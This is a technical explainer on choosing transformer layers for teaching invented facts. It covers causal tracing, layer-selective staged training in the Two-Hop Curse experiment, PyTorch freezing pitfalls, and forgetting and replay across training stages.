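Results on rephrased questions varied much more. They were best in early layers (about 3 to 8), worse in the middle, somewhat better again around layers 20 to 25, and worse after that. (Yang and colleagues number layers from 0, so these are layers 4 to 9 and 21 to 26 in the numbering used here.) Yang and colleagues also measured how well the model kept its general abilities in mathematics, knowledge tests and translation. It kept them best when early or late layers were trained, and late layers did better than early ones. For Llama 3 8B, they chose the down-projection of layer 22, the 23rd from the bottom, because they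 preferred to protect general abilities and thought that more varied training text could make up for weaker results on rephrased questions. An experimenter who cared more about rephrased questions could use the same measurements to choose layer 5.

Successful training at layer 22 does not show that the model naturally keeps such facts there. As the 160 locations illustrate, if training is almost certain to succeed at the natural location and at nearly every other location, success gives almost no information about which one is natural. The success is also unsurprising, because a single down-projection in Llama 3 8B has $14{,}336 \times 4{,}096$ weights, or about 59 million, which is 59,000 for each of the 1,000 facts. Gradient descent will use any weights the experimenter leaves trainable, as long as changing them can affect the output.

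Perfect recall after training only a range of layers confirms that the range was large enough to store the facts. It doesn't show that training all the layers would have stored the facts in that range, or that the facts are in a form that a second lookup can use.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Causal tracing looks like a better guide, because it examines where a model processes a fact before anyone trains it further. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer, as the fraction of the lost probability that restoring the activations recovered. Then they used ROME to rewrite the fact at one layer after another and measured the success of each edit as

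$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer were not generally easier to rewrite there, as they should be if tracing found the right place to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success and the tracing effect alone for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, so tracing added almost nothing once the layer was known.

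The choice of layer mattered less than the figure of 94.7% suggests. Average rewrite scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation presumably comes from that one layer. ROME probably fails there because it makes the new fact depend on the subject's name, and no attention remains after the last layer to carry information from the name to the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning doesn't have to tie a fact to the name's position.

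The results were similar with other editing methods, including fine-tuning one MLP layer or five adjacent ones. Hase and colleagues also varied the task, for example by trying to erase or strengthen the old fact. Across every combination, tracing improved the prediction by at most 3.2 percentage points. Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, and that an edit to another layer can override the stored version. They tested only GPT-J and the older GPT-2 XL, on short factual prompts.

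In a follow-up that covers newer models, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B on five sets of facts. Using one fixed layer per model and dataset worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On one standard dataset, Llama 2 scored 0.967 with the fixed layer and 0.969 with the best layer for each fact. The good layers were similar across datasets but lay in different parts of different models. Causal tracing could miss them. On a set of biographical facts, the layer chosen this way in Gemma scored 0.68, while the best fixed layer scored 0.85.

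Datta and colleagues propose using gradients to find good layers instead. For each layer, they compute the gradient of the loss for the old answer and for the new answer, and choose the layer where the product of the two, summed over many facts, is largest. This generally picked better layers than tracing did, and it is much faster than trying them all. It doesn't directly apply to Russ and Hay, though, because an invented fact has no old answer.

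### Learning a fact and using it

Hase and colleagues found that facts can go almost anywhere, while Feng and colleagues found that the location matters a great deal. These results need not conflict, because they measure different things. Hase and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer to the edited prompt. They repeated the analysis with rephrased prompts, and with similar subjects whose answers should stay the same, but they did not test whether the model could draw conclusions from the new fact. By their criterion, the last two rows of the freezing table would be equally successful, since the facts have a mean rank of 0.00 in both and the rows differ only in the columns for implications.

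So a layer can be good for learning a fact but bad for using it. Feng and colleagues conclude that an edit should change a fact at every depth, so that the changed fact works in either hop. In an experiment on layer order, the experimenter must instead pick the depth that suits the hop, because a fact present at every depth would leave nothing to test.

Datta and colleagues' results also show this distinction. They report both rewrite accuracy and portability, which measures how well an edited fact carries over to related questions. In GPT-2 XL, using the layer their method selected instead of randomly chosen layers raised rewrite accuracy from 0.85 to 0.99 but left portability at 0.48. In Gemma 3 12B, both improved, with portability rising from 0.45 to 0.52. Whether optimising for the edited fact also helps with its consequences may therefore depend on the model.

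A different experiment seems to be evidence against training a high range of layers for second-hop facts. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on 20 pairs of invented facts, such as the capital of a country and the animal that capital is famous for. They then restored the original weights one layer after another. When the training text stated the facts directly, accuracy on simple questions depended on changes in the middle layers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts depended on changes in the lowest third. They conclude that only those low layers store facts in a form usable for reasoning.

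In the freezing table, the last 8 layers of OLMo learned facts that served well as second hops, which contradicts the word "only". The difference between restoring and freezing can explain this conflict. Zhang, Li and Wu trained all the layers together and then removed changes, so their result shows where unrestricted training put the usable part. Multiple choice also resembles a first hop, because the model has to recall the animal and then find the letter that goes with it. Their result is good evidence for a low first-hop range in Llama 3 8B, but weak evidence against a high second-hop range.

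They also found that the training text had a large effect. In a second version, the text never stated a fact directly. For example, a passage might give three cities a colour each and then mention that the capital of the country has the colour green. Accuracy on simple questions was 100% with either version, but accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 38.8% to 92.5% with the second. The prompts included five worked examples. Both hops were new, as they are for Russ and Hay. An experimenter who compares layer ranges should therefore use the same training text for all of them, because differences in the text could easily hide the effect of depth.

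### Ranges for a 32-layer model

For Llama 3 8B and the facts about Russ and Hay, a reasonable choice is to train layers 3 to 10 on the marriages and layers 21 to 32 on the birthplaces, and to keep all other layers frozen throughout.

For the marriages, several findings suggest training the lower third of the layers. The informative components for first hops in OLMo were in the early and middle layers. In Zhang, Li and Wu's experiments on Llama 3 8B, changes in the lowest third of the layers carried the facts that the model could use beyond simple questions. Results on rephrased questions peaked in layers 4 to 9. The upper limit is layer 10 because Biran and colleagues found that the bridge became readable in Llama 3 8B around layer 9 when the model answered two-hop questions correctly and around layer 12 when it didn't. With a wider range, such as 1 to 16, training could put Russ's marriage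 in layer 16, where "Hay" might appear too late. The lower limit matters less, and starting at layer 1 would probably work too.

Layers 11 to 20 separate the two sets of facts, and the model can use them to move "Hay" to the last position. Even a marriage stored in layer 10 and a birthplace stored in layer 21 are 11 layers apart. If the ranges touched, some pairs of facts might be in the right order but too close together.

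It is harder to say where the birthplaces should begin, because models differ in when the bridge reaches the last token. In OLMo, Feng and colleagues found that attention heads at layer 26 probably carry it there, so only the last few layers could use it. In their editing study, Zhang and colleagues place the second lookup earlier in GPT-J. The vector at the last token pointed most strongly to the bridge at layers 15 to 17 and to the answer at layers 21 to 24. When they weakened the bridge in the outputs of individual MLPs, the answer became less probable at layers 17 to 21, which corresponds to about layers 19 to 24 in a 32-layer model. When they asked for the same fact directly, they found no such build-up of the subject at the last token.

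Starting at layer 21 is a compromise. The range includes most of the depth that the GPT-J results suggest, the second peak for rephrased questions (layers 21 to 26) and all 8 layers that worked in OLMo. Starting lower would bring back the token-position problem, because training could store the birthplace at the token "Hay", which the two-hop question doesn't contain. Starting at layer 25 would better prevent this and match the OLMo experiment exactly, but it would leave out the layers where GPT-J does the lookup.

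Causal tracing with ordinary prompts can't show which layers to train. For "Hay was born in", it would probably highlight early MLPs at "Hay", which would suggest training the low range of layers for the birthplaces as well.

Within each range, it makes sense to train whole layers. Yang and colleagues got better results on rephrased questions from training whole layers and whole MLPs than from training single matrices, and in OLMo the late attention heads stored part of the facts. However, training whole layers does more damage to general abilities. Yang and colleagues also tried training several layers at once but dropped the idea because it performed poorly and disrupted the model. Feng and colleagues trained 8 or 24 layers without losing the facts, but they used far fewer facts and a low learning rate. These results are a reason to start with a learning rate of around $3 \times 10^{-6}$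 and to test the model's general abilities after training.

Before the full experiment, one can test each range of layers with questions that combine a newly taught fact with one the model already knows, like those in the OLMo study. One copy of the model could be trained in layers 3 to 10 on the fact that Russ lives in Tokyo, then asked which language people speak in Russ's city. A separate copy could be trained in layers 21 to 32 on the fact that Russ is the mayor of Tokyo, then asked for the mayor of the city with the temple. If the model recalls the taught fact but fails the question built on it, other learning rates are worth trying before a different range. If both tests succeed, a later failure on Russ and Hay is harder to attribute to the choice of layers.

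Findings by Biran and colleagues are one reason to try a lower range as well. In Llama 3 8B, correct two-hop answers became readable at layer 13.5 on average, much earlier than in GPT-J. The bridge may still be available in the residual stream at layer 21, but in GPT-J its signal peaked before the answer's did. A second run with the birthplaces in layers 13 to 20 would cover the possibility that the bridge signal has faded by layer 21.

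It is sensible to start by scaling the ranges in proportion when a model has a different number of layers. Yang and colleagues did this with single layers when they moved from a 28-layer Qwen model to larger ones with up to 80 layers. Edits at the scaled position worked well, but so did edits at the original layer number, as one would expect if nearly every layer can learn a fact. Yang and colleagues measured recall, rephrasing and general abilities, but not whether the models could draw conclusions from the new facts, so the half-known questions are still needed for each new model.

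## Running the staged training and its controls

*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes the first version of the staged experiment, and their later paper describes it the same way. They ran it on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Their layer ranges differ from those suggested above, but the procedure works for any pair of ranges.

### The invented facts

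The dataset has 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Balesni and colleagues wrote four question-and-answer pairs for each triplet. The first-hop question asks who Russ is married to, and the second-hop question asks where Hay was born. The questions in the other two pairs ask in which city Russ's spouse was born. The chain-of-thought (CoT) answer gives Hay's name before the city, while the direct answer is just "Showing".

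They divided the triplets into 450 "demonstrated" and 243 "undemonstrated" ones. For a demonstrated triplet, the training data contains all four pairs. For an undemonstrated triplet, it contains only the two single facts. Templates supply 30 paraphrases of every pair, which gives 68,580 training examples:

| Type of pair | Triplets | Versions | Paraphrases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-hop | 693 | 1 | 30 | 20,790 |
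| Second-hop | 693 | 1 | 30 | 20,790 |
| Two-hop (demonstrated only) | 450 | 2 (CoT and direct) | 30 | 27,000 |
| Total | | | | 68,580 |

The test consists of two-hop questions about the 243 undemonstrated triplets. If Russ's triplet is one of these, nothing in training links Russ directly to Showing, so the model can answer "Showing" reliably only by going through Hay.

Success on the demonstrated triplets would be much weaker evidence, because the model can memorise the city that goes with each first person. These triplets are in the training data to give the model practice with two-hop questions and train it towards a general way of answering them. They also make a failure on the test more informative, because the model has learned from 13,500 direct two-hop answers what kind of answer the question needs.

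The CoT examples also help in interpreting the CoT score, because without them a low score might just mean that the model hadn't learned the format. When Balesni and colleagues left them out of ordinary, unstaged training, the model still learned the single facts but did much worse on CoT questions. Direct accuracy was at chance with or without the examples.

An instruction before each question specifies which kind of answer the model should give. For the direct version, the model must answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the instruction also introduces the people as characters from a fictional saga called "Spouses". Anyone repeating the experiment should use the same instructions in training and testing, as Balesni and colleagues did, because changing the format can make a model fail to recall a fact it has learned.

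### The three stages

The staged procedure splits the training data by type of pair and trains on one type at a time. In pseudocode:

```
model = Llama 3 8B Instruct

for each cycle:
    train(model, first_hop_pairs,  trainable = layers 0-12)
    train(model, second_hop_pairs, trainable = layers 12-24)
    train(model, two_hop_pairs,    trainable = all layers)

function train(model, data, trainable):
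    freeze every weight outside `trainable`
    saved = copy of the frozen weights
    optimiser = new AdamW(trainable weights only)
    for each batch in data:
        loss = average of -log p(answer | question)
        compute the gradient of the loss
        update the trainable weights
        clear the gradients
    stop with an error if a frozen weight differs from `saved`
```

The three calls to `train` follow Balesni and colleagues' procedure. The function itself is one safe way to implement the freeze, as explained below. The cycle repeats because each stage can erase what the model learned in an earlier one.

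The two-hop stage updates every layer, so it can alter what the earlier stages stored. But its training data contains only demonstrated triplets. The facts the test depends on, such as Russ's marriage, appear in training only when their assigned layers are the only ones being updated.

Balesni and colleagues list these settings for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW ($\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$) |
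| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$, decreasing linearly |
| Weight decay | 0 |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1 |
| Number format | bfloat16 (16 bits) |
| Batch size per GPU | 4, with gradients accumulated over 4 batches |
| Effective batch size | 16 |
| Hardware | 4 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each |

The reported batch size of 16 is doubtful. With four GPUs, 4 examples per GPU and 4 accumulated batches, each update would use 64 examples. For another experiment in the same paper, the listed settings are 1 example per GPU and an effective batch size of 4, which does count all four GPUs. The difference matters because one pass through the first-hop pairs takes about 1,300 updates with batches of 16 and only 325 with batches of 64.

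The paper also leaves several parts of the staged procedure unclear:

- Layer 12 appears in both ranges. They count layers from 0, and Python, the usual language for such code, leaves out the last number of a range. On that reading, the ranges are layers 1 to 12 and 13 to 24 in the numbering used here, with no overlap. If both end points count, the 13th layer learns marriages and birthplaces.
- They don't mention the embedding table, which turns each token into its first vector, or the output head. "Other layers frozen" may or may not cover these.
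- The single epoch could apply to each stage or only to the unstaged baseline. It is also unclear whether the learning rate starts again at $10^{-5}$ in each stage.
- They "repeat" the stages "twice", which could mean two cycles in total or a first cycle and two repeats. With one epoch per stage, the model would see each fact 60 times in two cycles and 90 times in three, compared with 30 times in the baseline.

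Balesni and colleagues have released their code, so these points can be checked before an exact replication. In a new experiment, it is safer to use ranges that don't overlap and to freeze the embedding table and output head during the one-hop stages.

On either reading, the ranges put the facts in the right order, but they touch, so some pairs of facts may be too close together. The last seven or eight layers, where new second-hop facts worked well in OLMo, also stay frozen while the model learns the birthplaces, so the birthplaces may be stored where a second lookup can't use them.

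### Keeping the frozen weights unchanged

In PyTorch, the software library that Balesni and colleagues used, the usual way to freeze a weight is to set its `requires_grad` flag to false, so that PyTorch stops computing a gradient for it. This is often enough, but the optimiser controls whether a weight changes, and it doesn't check the flag.

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight: $m$ for its gradient $g$, and $v$ for the square of its gradient. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training, each update is

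$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. If $g = 0$, the average $m$ (the momentum) shrinks by only 10% per step, so a weight that was training a moment ago keeps moving.

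According to PyTorch's official documentation, optimisers take a step when a gradient is zero and skip the step when it is None. A user called ptrblck demonstrates this on PyTorch's forum, in the thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, using a model with a single weight and a learning rate of 1. After ptrblck froze the weight, an update with a gradient of zero still moved it from −2.61 to −3.19. When ptrblck instead set the gradient to None, the next update left the weight unchanged.

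Current versions of PyTorch delete gradients by default when the training code clears them, so ordinary freezing usually works. Problems arise when the same optimiser carries over from one stage to the next and the code either fills gradients with zeros or "freezes" layers by multiplying their gradients by zero.

The size of the resulting drift is easy to estimate. Suppose that the last update before the freeze moved a weight by $\eta r$. With zero gradients, $m$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and $\sqrt{v}$ by $\sqrt{0.999}$, so at a constant learning rate the total further movement is

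$$\eta r \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.999}}\right)^k \approx 9\,\eta r$$

or about nine ordinary steps. In a log of the frozen weights, this would appear as a movement that is largest right after a stage begins and has almost stopped 50 steps later. The drift comes entirely from old gradients. During the second stage, it would push the lower layers a little further in the direction of the marriages, but it can't store any birthplaces there.

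Weight decay instead shrinks every frozen weight by the same proportion at each step throughout the stage. In the forum thread *Parameters with requires_grad = False are updated during training*, Doyup asked about frozen weights that kept changing, and another user replied that either momentum or weight decay can cause this even if the gradients are zero. In the thread *How to freeze or fix the specific(subset, partial) weight in convolution filter*, a user who had already set momentum to zero found that the weights stopped changing only once weight decay was zero too.

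Balesni and colleagues set weight decay to zero, but PyTorch's AdamW defaults to 0.01. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, that default would shrink the frozen weights by about 0.01% over 1,300 steps. The shrinkage is too small to affect the facts much, and it contains no information about them. But it would make an exact comparison of the frozen weights fail, unless they are stored in 16 bits, where rounding would hide it.

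Leaving the embedding table trainable is more serious, because training can then store the new facts outside the chosen layers. This can happen if the code freezes a list of layers that doesn't include the table. "Hay" is a single token, so it has its own row in the table. Training could write Hay's birthplace into that row, where every layer could read it, and the fact would no longer be confined to the upper range. The signs would be changed rows for the characters' names and different activations at "Hay" below the first trained layer. A trainable output head can also store part of a fact, but above all the layers.

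Some models use the same table for the input embeddings and the output head. The smaller Llama 3.2 models do this, while Llama 3 8B has separate tables. When the table is shared, training the output head also changes the vectors that enter the first layer, even if the code seems to freeze the input embeddings.

To split the model across several GPUs, Balesni and colleagues used FSDP, a PyTorch method that groups weights into units and divides each unit among the GPUs. According to PyTorch's documentation, the weights in a unit must be either all frozen or all trainable, unless the user turns on an option that allows mixtures. Modules that share weights must also be in the same unit. Treating each layer as a unit suits layer-selective training, and an improper mixture tends to stop the program with an error rather than silently change frozen weights.

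The pseudocode avoids most of these problems by creating a new optimiser for each stage and giving it only the trainable weights. The optimiser has no old momentum for the frozen layers and can't apply weight decay to them. The person whose question ptrblck answered proposed the same filter, and ptrblck agreed that it is best to be explicit. Creating a new optimiser for each stage also lets the upper layers learn in the second stage, which they couldn't do if the code built one optimiser at the start from the lower layers alone.

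Comparing the weights before and after each one-hop stage is still worthwhile. Weights outside the range should be identical, and weights in each layer inside it should have changed. Printing the indices of the changed layers will also show whether layer 12 was in one range or both. The comparison has to happen before the two-hop stage, because that stage changes every layer.

### Scoring the answers

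Balesni and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always gave its most probable output. They tested the single facts with the same questions used in training, so a perfect score shows only that the model can recall each fact when asked a question it has already seen. The two-hop questions were new. They began each two-hop prompt with the same 20 worked examples, drawn at random from the training data.

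For the direct version, they allowed the model to output only cities that were correct answers to some test question. They also rejected any answer that contained the spouse's name, because a model that writes "Hay" is no longer reasoning latently. Restricting the output to these cities makes the test easier, since the model only has to rank Showing above the other test cities. If all 243 triplets have different cities, random guessing gets 0.4% right.

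Accuracy can miss partial progress. A model that raises the probability of the right city from 1 in 400 to 1 in 100 has learned something, but it may still prefer a wrong city every time. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the correct answers and compared it with the loss on the same answers in shuffled order, so that each question had some other question's city as its "answer". If $c_i$ is the right city for question $q_i$ and $c_{\pi(i)}$ is the shuffled one, the gap between the two losses over $n$ questions is

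$$L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(c_i \mid q_i)}{p(c_{\pi(i)} \mid q_i)}$$

This is about zero if the model has learned nothing about which city belongs to which question. In the example above, it would be $\log 4$, or about 1.4.

The gap is more informative than the loss itself. Suppose every triplet has its own city. A model that guesses evenly among all 693 cities has a loss of $\log 693 \approx 6.5$. If it learns to exclude the 450 cities that belong to demonstrated triplets, the loss falls to $\log 243 \approx 5.5$, even though it still can't connect Russ with Showing. The loss on shuffled answers falls by the same amount, so the gap stays at zero.

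### The three arms and their results

Balesni and colleagues compared three ways of training (arms) on the same facts:

| Arm | Order of the data | Layers trained on single facts | One-hop and CoT accuracy | Direct two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | All types together | All | Perfect on one-hop, high with CoT | Chance |
| Staged, all layers | One type at a time | All | Lower than mixed, above zero | Chance |
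| Staged, layer-selective | One type at a time | 0–12 for marriages, 12–24 for birthplaces | Lower than mixed, above zero | Chance |

Comparing the mixed arm with the staged all-layer arm shows the effect of staging, which could hide a benefit from better placement if training on one type of data at a time damages the model's memory. The staged arm also repeats its data, so the comparison doesn't isolate staging completely. But extra repetition would normally improve recall, so it probably doesn't explain the staged arm's lower scores.

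The two staged arms receive their data in the same order and differ in which layers can change during the one-hop stages. If direct accuracy had risen in both arms, staging would have been the likely cause. A rise only in the layer-selective arm would have suggested that restricting the layers caused it.

Neither happened. If layer order had been the only obstacle, direct accuracy should have risen sharply. Even a rise to 50% would have been hard to miss, since it would have meant about 120 correct answers out of 243, compared with one from guessing.

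The loss in the layer-selective arm fell slightly, but Balesni and colleagues describe it as still close to chance. The loss axis in their plot runs from about 5.4 to 6.4. Even at a loss of 5.4, the model typically gives the right city a probability of $e^{-5.4}$, or 0.45%, which is hardly better than an even guess among 243 cities. As the calculation with 693 cities shows, the loss could also fall slightly because the model learned more about which cities are possible answers. The fall is therefore weak evidence that placement helped the model combine facts.

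A fourth arm with the layer ranges swapped would make the fall in loss easier to interpret. It would train the marriages in layers 12 to 24 and the birthplaces in layers 0 to 12, and leave everything else the same. The layer-selective arm places the facts differently from the staged all-layer arm, but it also has fewer trainable weights during the one-hop stages. Swapping the ranges reverses the order of the facts while keeping the number of trainable weights about the same. If the loss fell just as much, the order couldn't be the reason. This arm would also be essential if a future experiment found a real increase in accuracy.

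The lower one-hop scores in both staged arms limited how accurate their direct answers could be. For example, a model that recalls 80% of the marriages and 70% of the birthplaces, independently of each other, has both facts for only 56% of the triplets. It is better to score direct answers only on triplets for which the model recalls both facts, and to report how many there are. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, forgotten facts can't explain the whole failure, because the staged models still answered some two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the spouse's name first.

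## Preventing later stages from erasing earlier facts

During the second stage, the model trains on birthplaces for 325 to 1,300 consecutive updates, with no marriages in the training data. Training on new data often destroys what a neural network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Balesni and colleagues repeated their stages to limit forgetting, but their staged models still recalled fewer facts than the model trained on everything at once.

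The reason is visible in the loss. Let $L_1$ be the loss on the marriages and $L_2$ the loss on the birthplaces. Mixed training lowers $L_1 + L_2$, while the second stage follows the gradient of $L_2$ alone. A small step of size $\eta$ then changes the marriage loss by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_1 \cdot \nabla L_2$$

where both gradients cover only the trainable weights. If they point in similar directions, the marriages improve, and if they point in opposite directions, the marriages get worse. Nothing in the second stage corrects the damage. And once the model recalls the marriages almost perfectly, $L_1$ is close to zero and can hardly fall any further, so any large effect on it has to be harmful.

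### Two facts and one shared weight

Freezing the lower layers preserves the weights that learned the marriages. It doesn't preserve the upper layers that turn their output into an answer.

A toy model with an early weight $a$ and a late weight $b$ shows the problem. The output is $ab$ for the marriage prompt, where the right answer is 1, and $b$ for the birthplace prompt, where the right answer is 2. The two facts share only $b$, which starts at 1.

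The first stage trains $a$ with $b$ frozen until $a = 1$ and the marriage output is correct. The second stage freezes $a$ and trains $b$ on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-2)^2$. The gradient is $b - 2$, so $b$ rises to 2. This corrects the birthplace but doubles the marriage output to 2, even though $a$ hasn't changed. In mixed training, the marriage error $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ would have added the term $a(ab-1)$ to the gradient for $b$, which counteracts the increase in $b$ as soon as $ab$ exceeds 1.

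In Llama 3 8B, with the ranges suggested earlier, layers 21 to 32 correspond to $b$. When someone asks who Russ is married to, "Hay" has to pass through those layers to reach the output, and the second stage has changed them. Returning to the marriages in the next cycle can also damage the birthplace facts, because it changes layers 3 to 10, and the birthplace weights higher up then receive inputs that differ from those they were trained on.

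### Repeating the cycle

In the toy model, one repetition repairs everything. The second cycle trains $a$ with $b$ at 2, arrives at $a = 0.5$, and both answers are right. This is too optimistic, because in a transformer the birthplace prompt also passes through the lower layers. Suppose instead that the birthplace output is $(1+a)b$ and should be 3. If each stage runs until its own fact is exactly right, the outputs are:

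| Cycle | After stage 1: marriage | After stage 1: birthplace | After stage 2: marriage | After stage 2: birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.07 | 3 |

Each range gradually adapts to the other. At the end of every cycle, the fact trained last is exactly right, and the error on the other fact shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.07 over successive cycles. The error shrinks only because some pair of weights satisfies both facts. If the two facts needed different values of a single weight, each stage would undo the other, however often the cycle ran.

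Balesni and colleagues train the model on marriages first, then birthplaces, then two-hop questions, so two later stages could erase the marriages and one could erase the birthplaces. The last stage's chain-of-thought answers rehearse both facts for each of the 450 demonstrated triplets, but the stage contains nothing about the 243 triplets in the test. Average one-hop recall across all the triplets could therefore overstate recall of the facts needed for the test.

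Measuring recall after every stage, separately for the two groups of triplets, would show which stage causes forgetting, which a single score at the end can't. If recall of the marriages falls during the second stage, the changed upper layers must be responsible, since nothing else has changed. If it falls during the third, the two-hop training is responsible. If recall of the birthplaces falls when the model trains on the marriages again, the cause is the change in the lower layers. Comparing each drop with the one at the same stage of the previous cycle would show whether further cycles are worth running.

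Repeating documents in a fixed order may also reverse some forgetting. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on 100 news articles. They took ten gradient steps on each article in turn and went through the same sequence five times. On the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as expected until about the 60th article, then started to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had recovered from more than half of the forgetting. This effect, which they call anticipatory recovery, disappeared when they shuffled the order on every pass.

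Yang and colleagues found that neighbouring articles come to have similar effects on the weights, so training on one also lowers the loss on those just before and after it. This includes the first and last articles, which are neighbours in a cycle. The model can't have learned the order of the articles by reading it, because no two ever appeared together.

If the same recovery happened in staged training, the two-hop stage would help restore the marriage facts just before the test. It would be unwise to rely on this, because the recovery was weaker when more of the lower layers were frozen, and layer-selective training freezes most of the model during the one-hop stages. In that experiment, each article also got only ten steps, while each stage here gets hundreds, and a run of two cycles gives the model little chance to learn the pattern.

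### Lost facts and lost access

A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still have the fact in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

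To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested facts, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model taken at step 150, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. They call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to this kind of question.

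*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), explains how access to facts can disappear and come back. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, for example two lists of cities. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed early, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though A never appeared again in training. After that, it slowly declined.

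They split the change in the model's output scores for each old fact $a$ into two parts:

$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the average change over all the old facts about the same attribute, and $v_a(t)$ is the part of the change specific to this fact. Subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. So the early collapse was a shared shift towards the new answers, which hid the old facts without damaging them. The shift grows while the model still gets the new facts wrong, and shrinks once the model has learned them individually, because it then interferes with the new facts too. The lasting damage comes from $v_a(t)$, which keeps growing.

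The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, when Palit and colleagues taught it facts about invented people with randomly assigned answers. When the new facts were about real products, the old facts didn't recover by themselves. A product often hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful. Even then, removing a single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts.

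The second stage of the Russ and Hay experiment resembles the case with recovery. Its answers are cities, the answers to the marriage questions are people, and the name "Hay" gives no clue to Showing. One would therefore expect recall of the marriages to drop sharply and then partly recover. Shortening the stage would then be a risky remedy, because it might end when recall is lowest. This prediction is tentative, since Palit and colleagues updated every layer.

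*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on one kind of fact at a time worsens the loss of earlier facts. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on four kinds of biographical fact. When all the training facts of one kind were new to the model, its accuracy on facts of that kind that it already knew was 56 percentage points lower than after training on known facts only. For the other three kinds, which still contained only known facts, the difference was 1 point. A stage made up entirely of invented marriages is an extreme case of this. Adding a small number of known facts late in training reduced the loss considerably.

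The retraining test of Zheng and colleagues is easy to apply after any stage. One copies the model, trains the copy briefly on half of the marriages and tests it on the other half. If recall of that other half returns, those marriages were still stored in the model. Only the copy is trained, so the test doesn't affect where the main model stores the facts.

### Replay and slower training

The most reliable remedy is replay, which mixes earlier data into later training. It puts back the missing term in the gradient:

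$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

In Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment, accuracy on the old questions was 11% after ordinary training on the new people. Replaying 20% of the old data raised this to 77%, and replaying 50% raised it to 81%. Of the methods that used no old data, freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early worked best, at 44%. A method that penalises changes to important weights reached only 13%. In every case, the model still learned at least 99% of the new facts.

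*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, by Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), offers a theoretical reason for the difference. It shows that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, penalties on weight changes alter how fast training converges but not where it ends up, whereas replay changes the end point. Halving the learning rate in the toy model similarly delays $b$ from reaching 2 but doesn't prevent it.

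In practice, a lower learning rate helps somewhat. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed Spanish loss. Lower rates preserved more English, but with diminishing returns, and half the rate needed about twice the steps. With replay, the models kept most of their English even at a high rate. Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity, but 693 marriages and 693 birthplaces are very little for a model with 8 billion weights. Neither a lower rate nor a shorter stage affects the experimenter's control over where facts are stored, because the set of trainable weights stays the same.

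Replay does affect where facts are stored. Suppose the second stage mixes marriages in with the birthplaces while only layers 21 to 32 can change. When the model starts to forget a marriage, training can repair it only in those layers, where the experimenter didn't want it. In the simple version of the toy model, with $a$ frozen at 1, replay leads to $b = 1.5$, a compromise that gets both facts wrong by 0.5. Unfreezing all the layers lets training find a solution that fits both facts, but then the marriages may end up anywhere. Replay through all layers therefore preserves the facts best but also weakens control over their placement the most. If the model still failed at two-hop questions, the experimenter could no longer say that the facts were in the right order.

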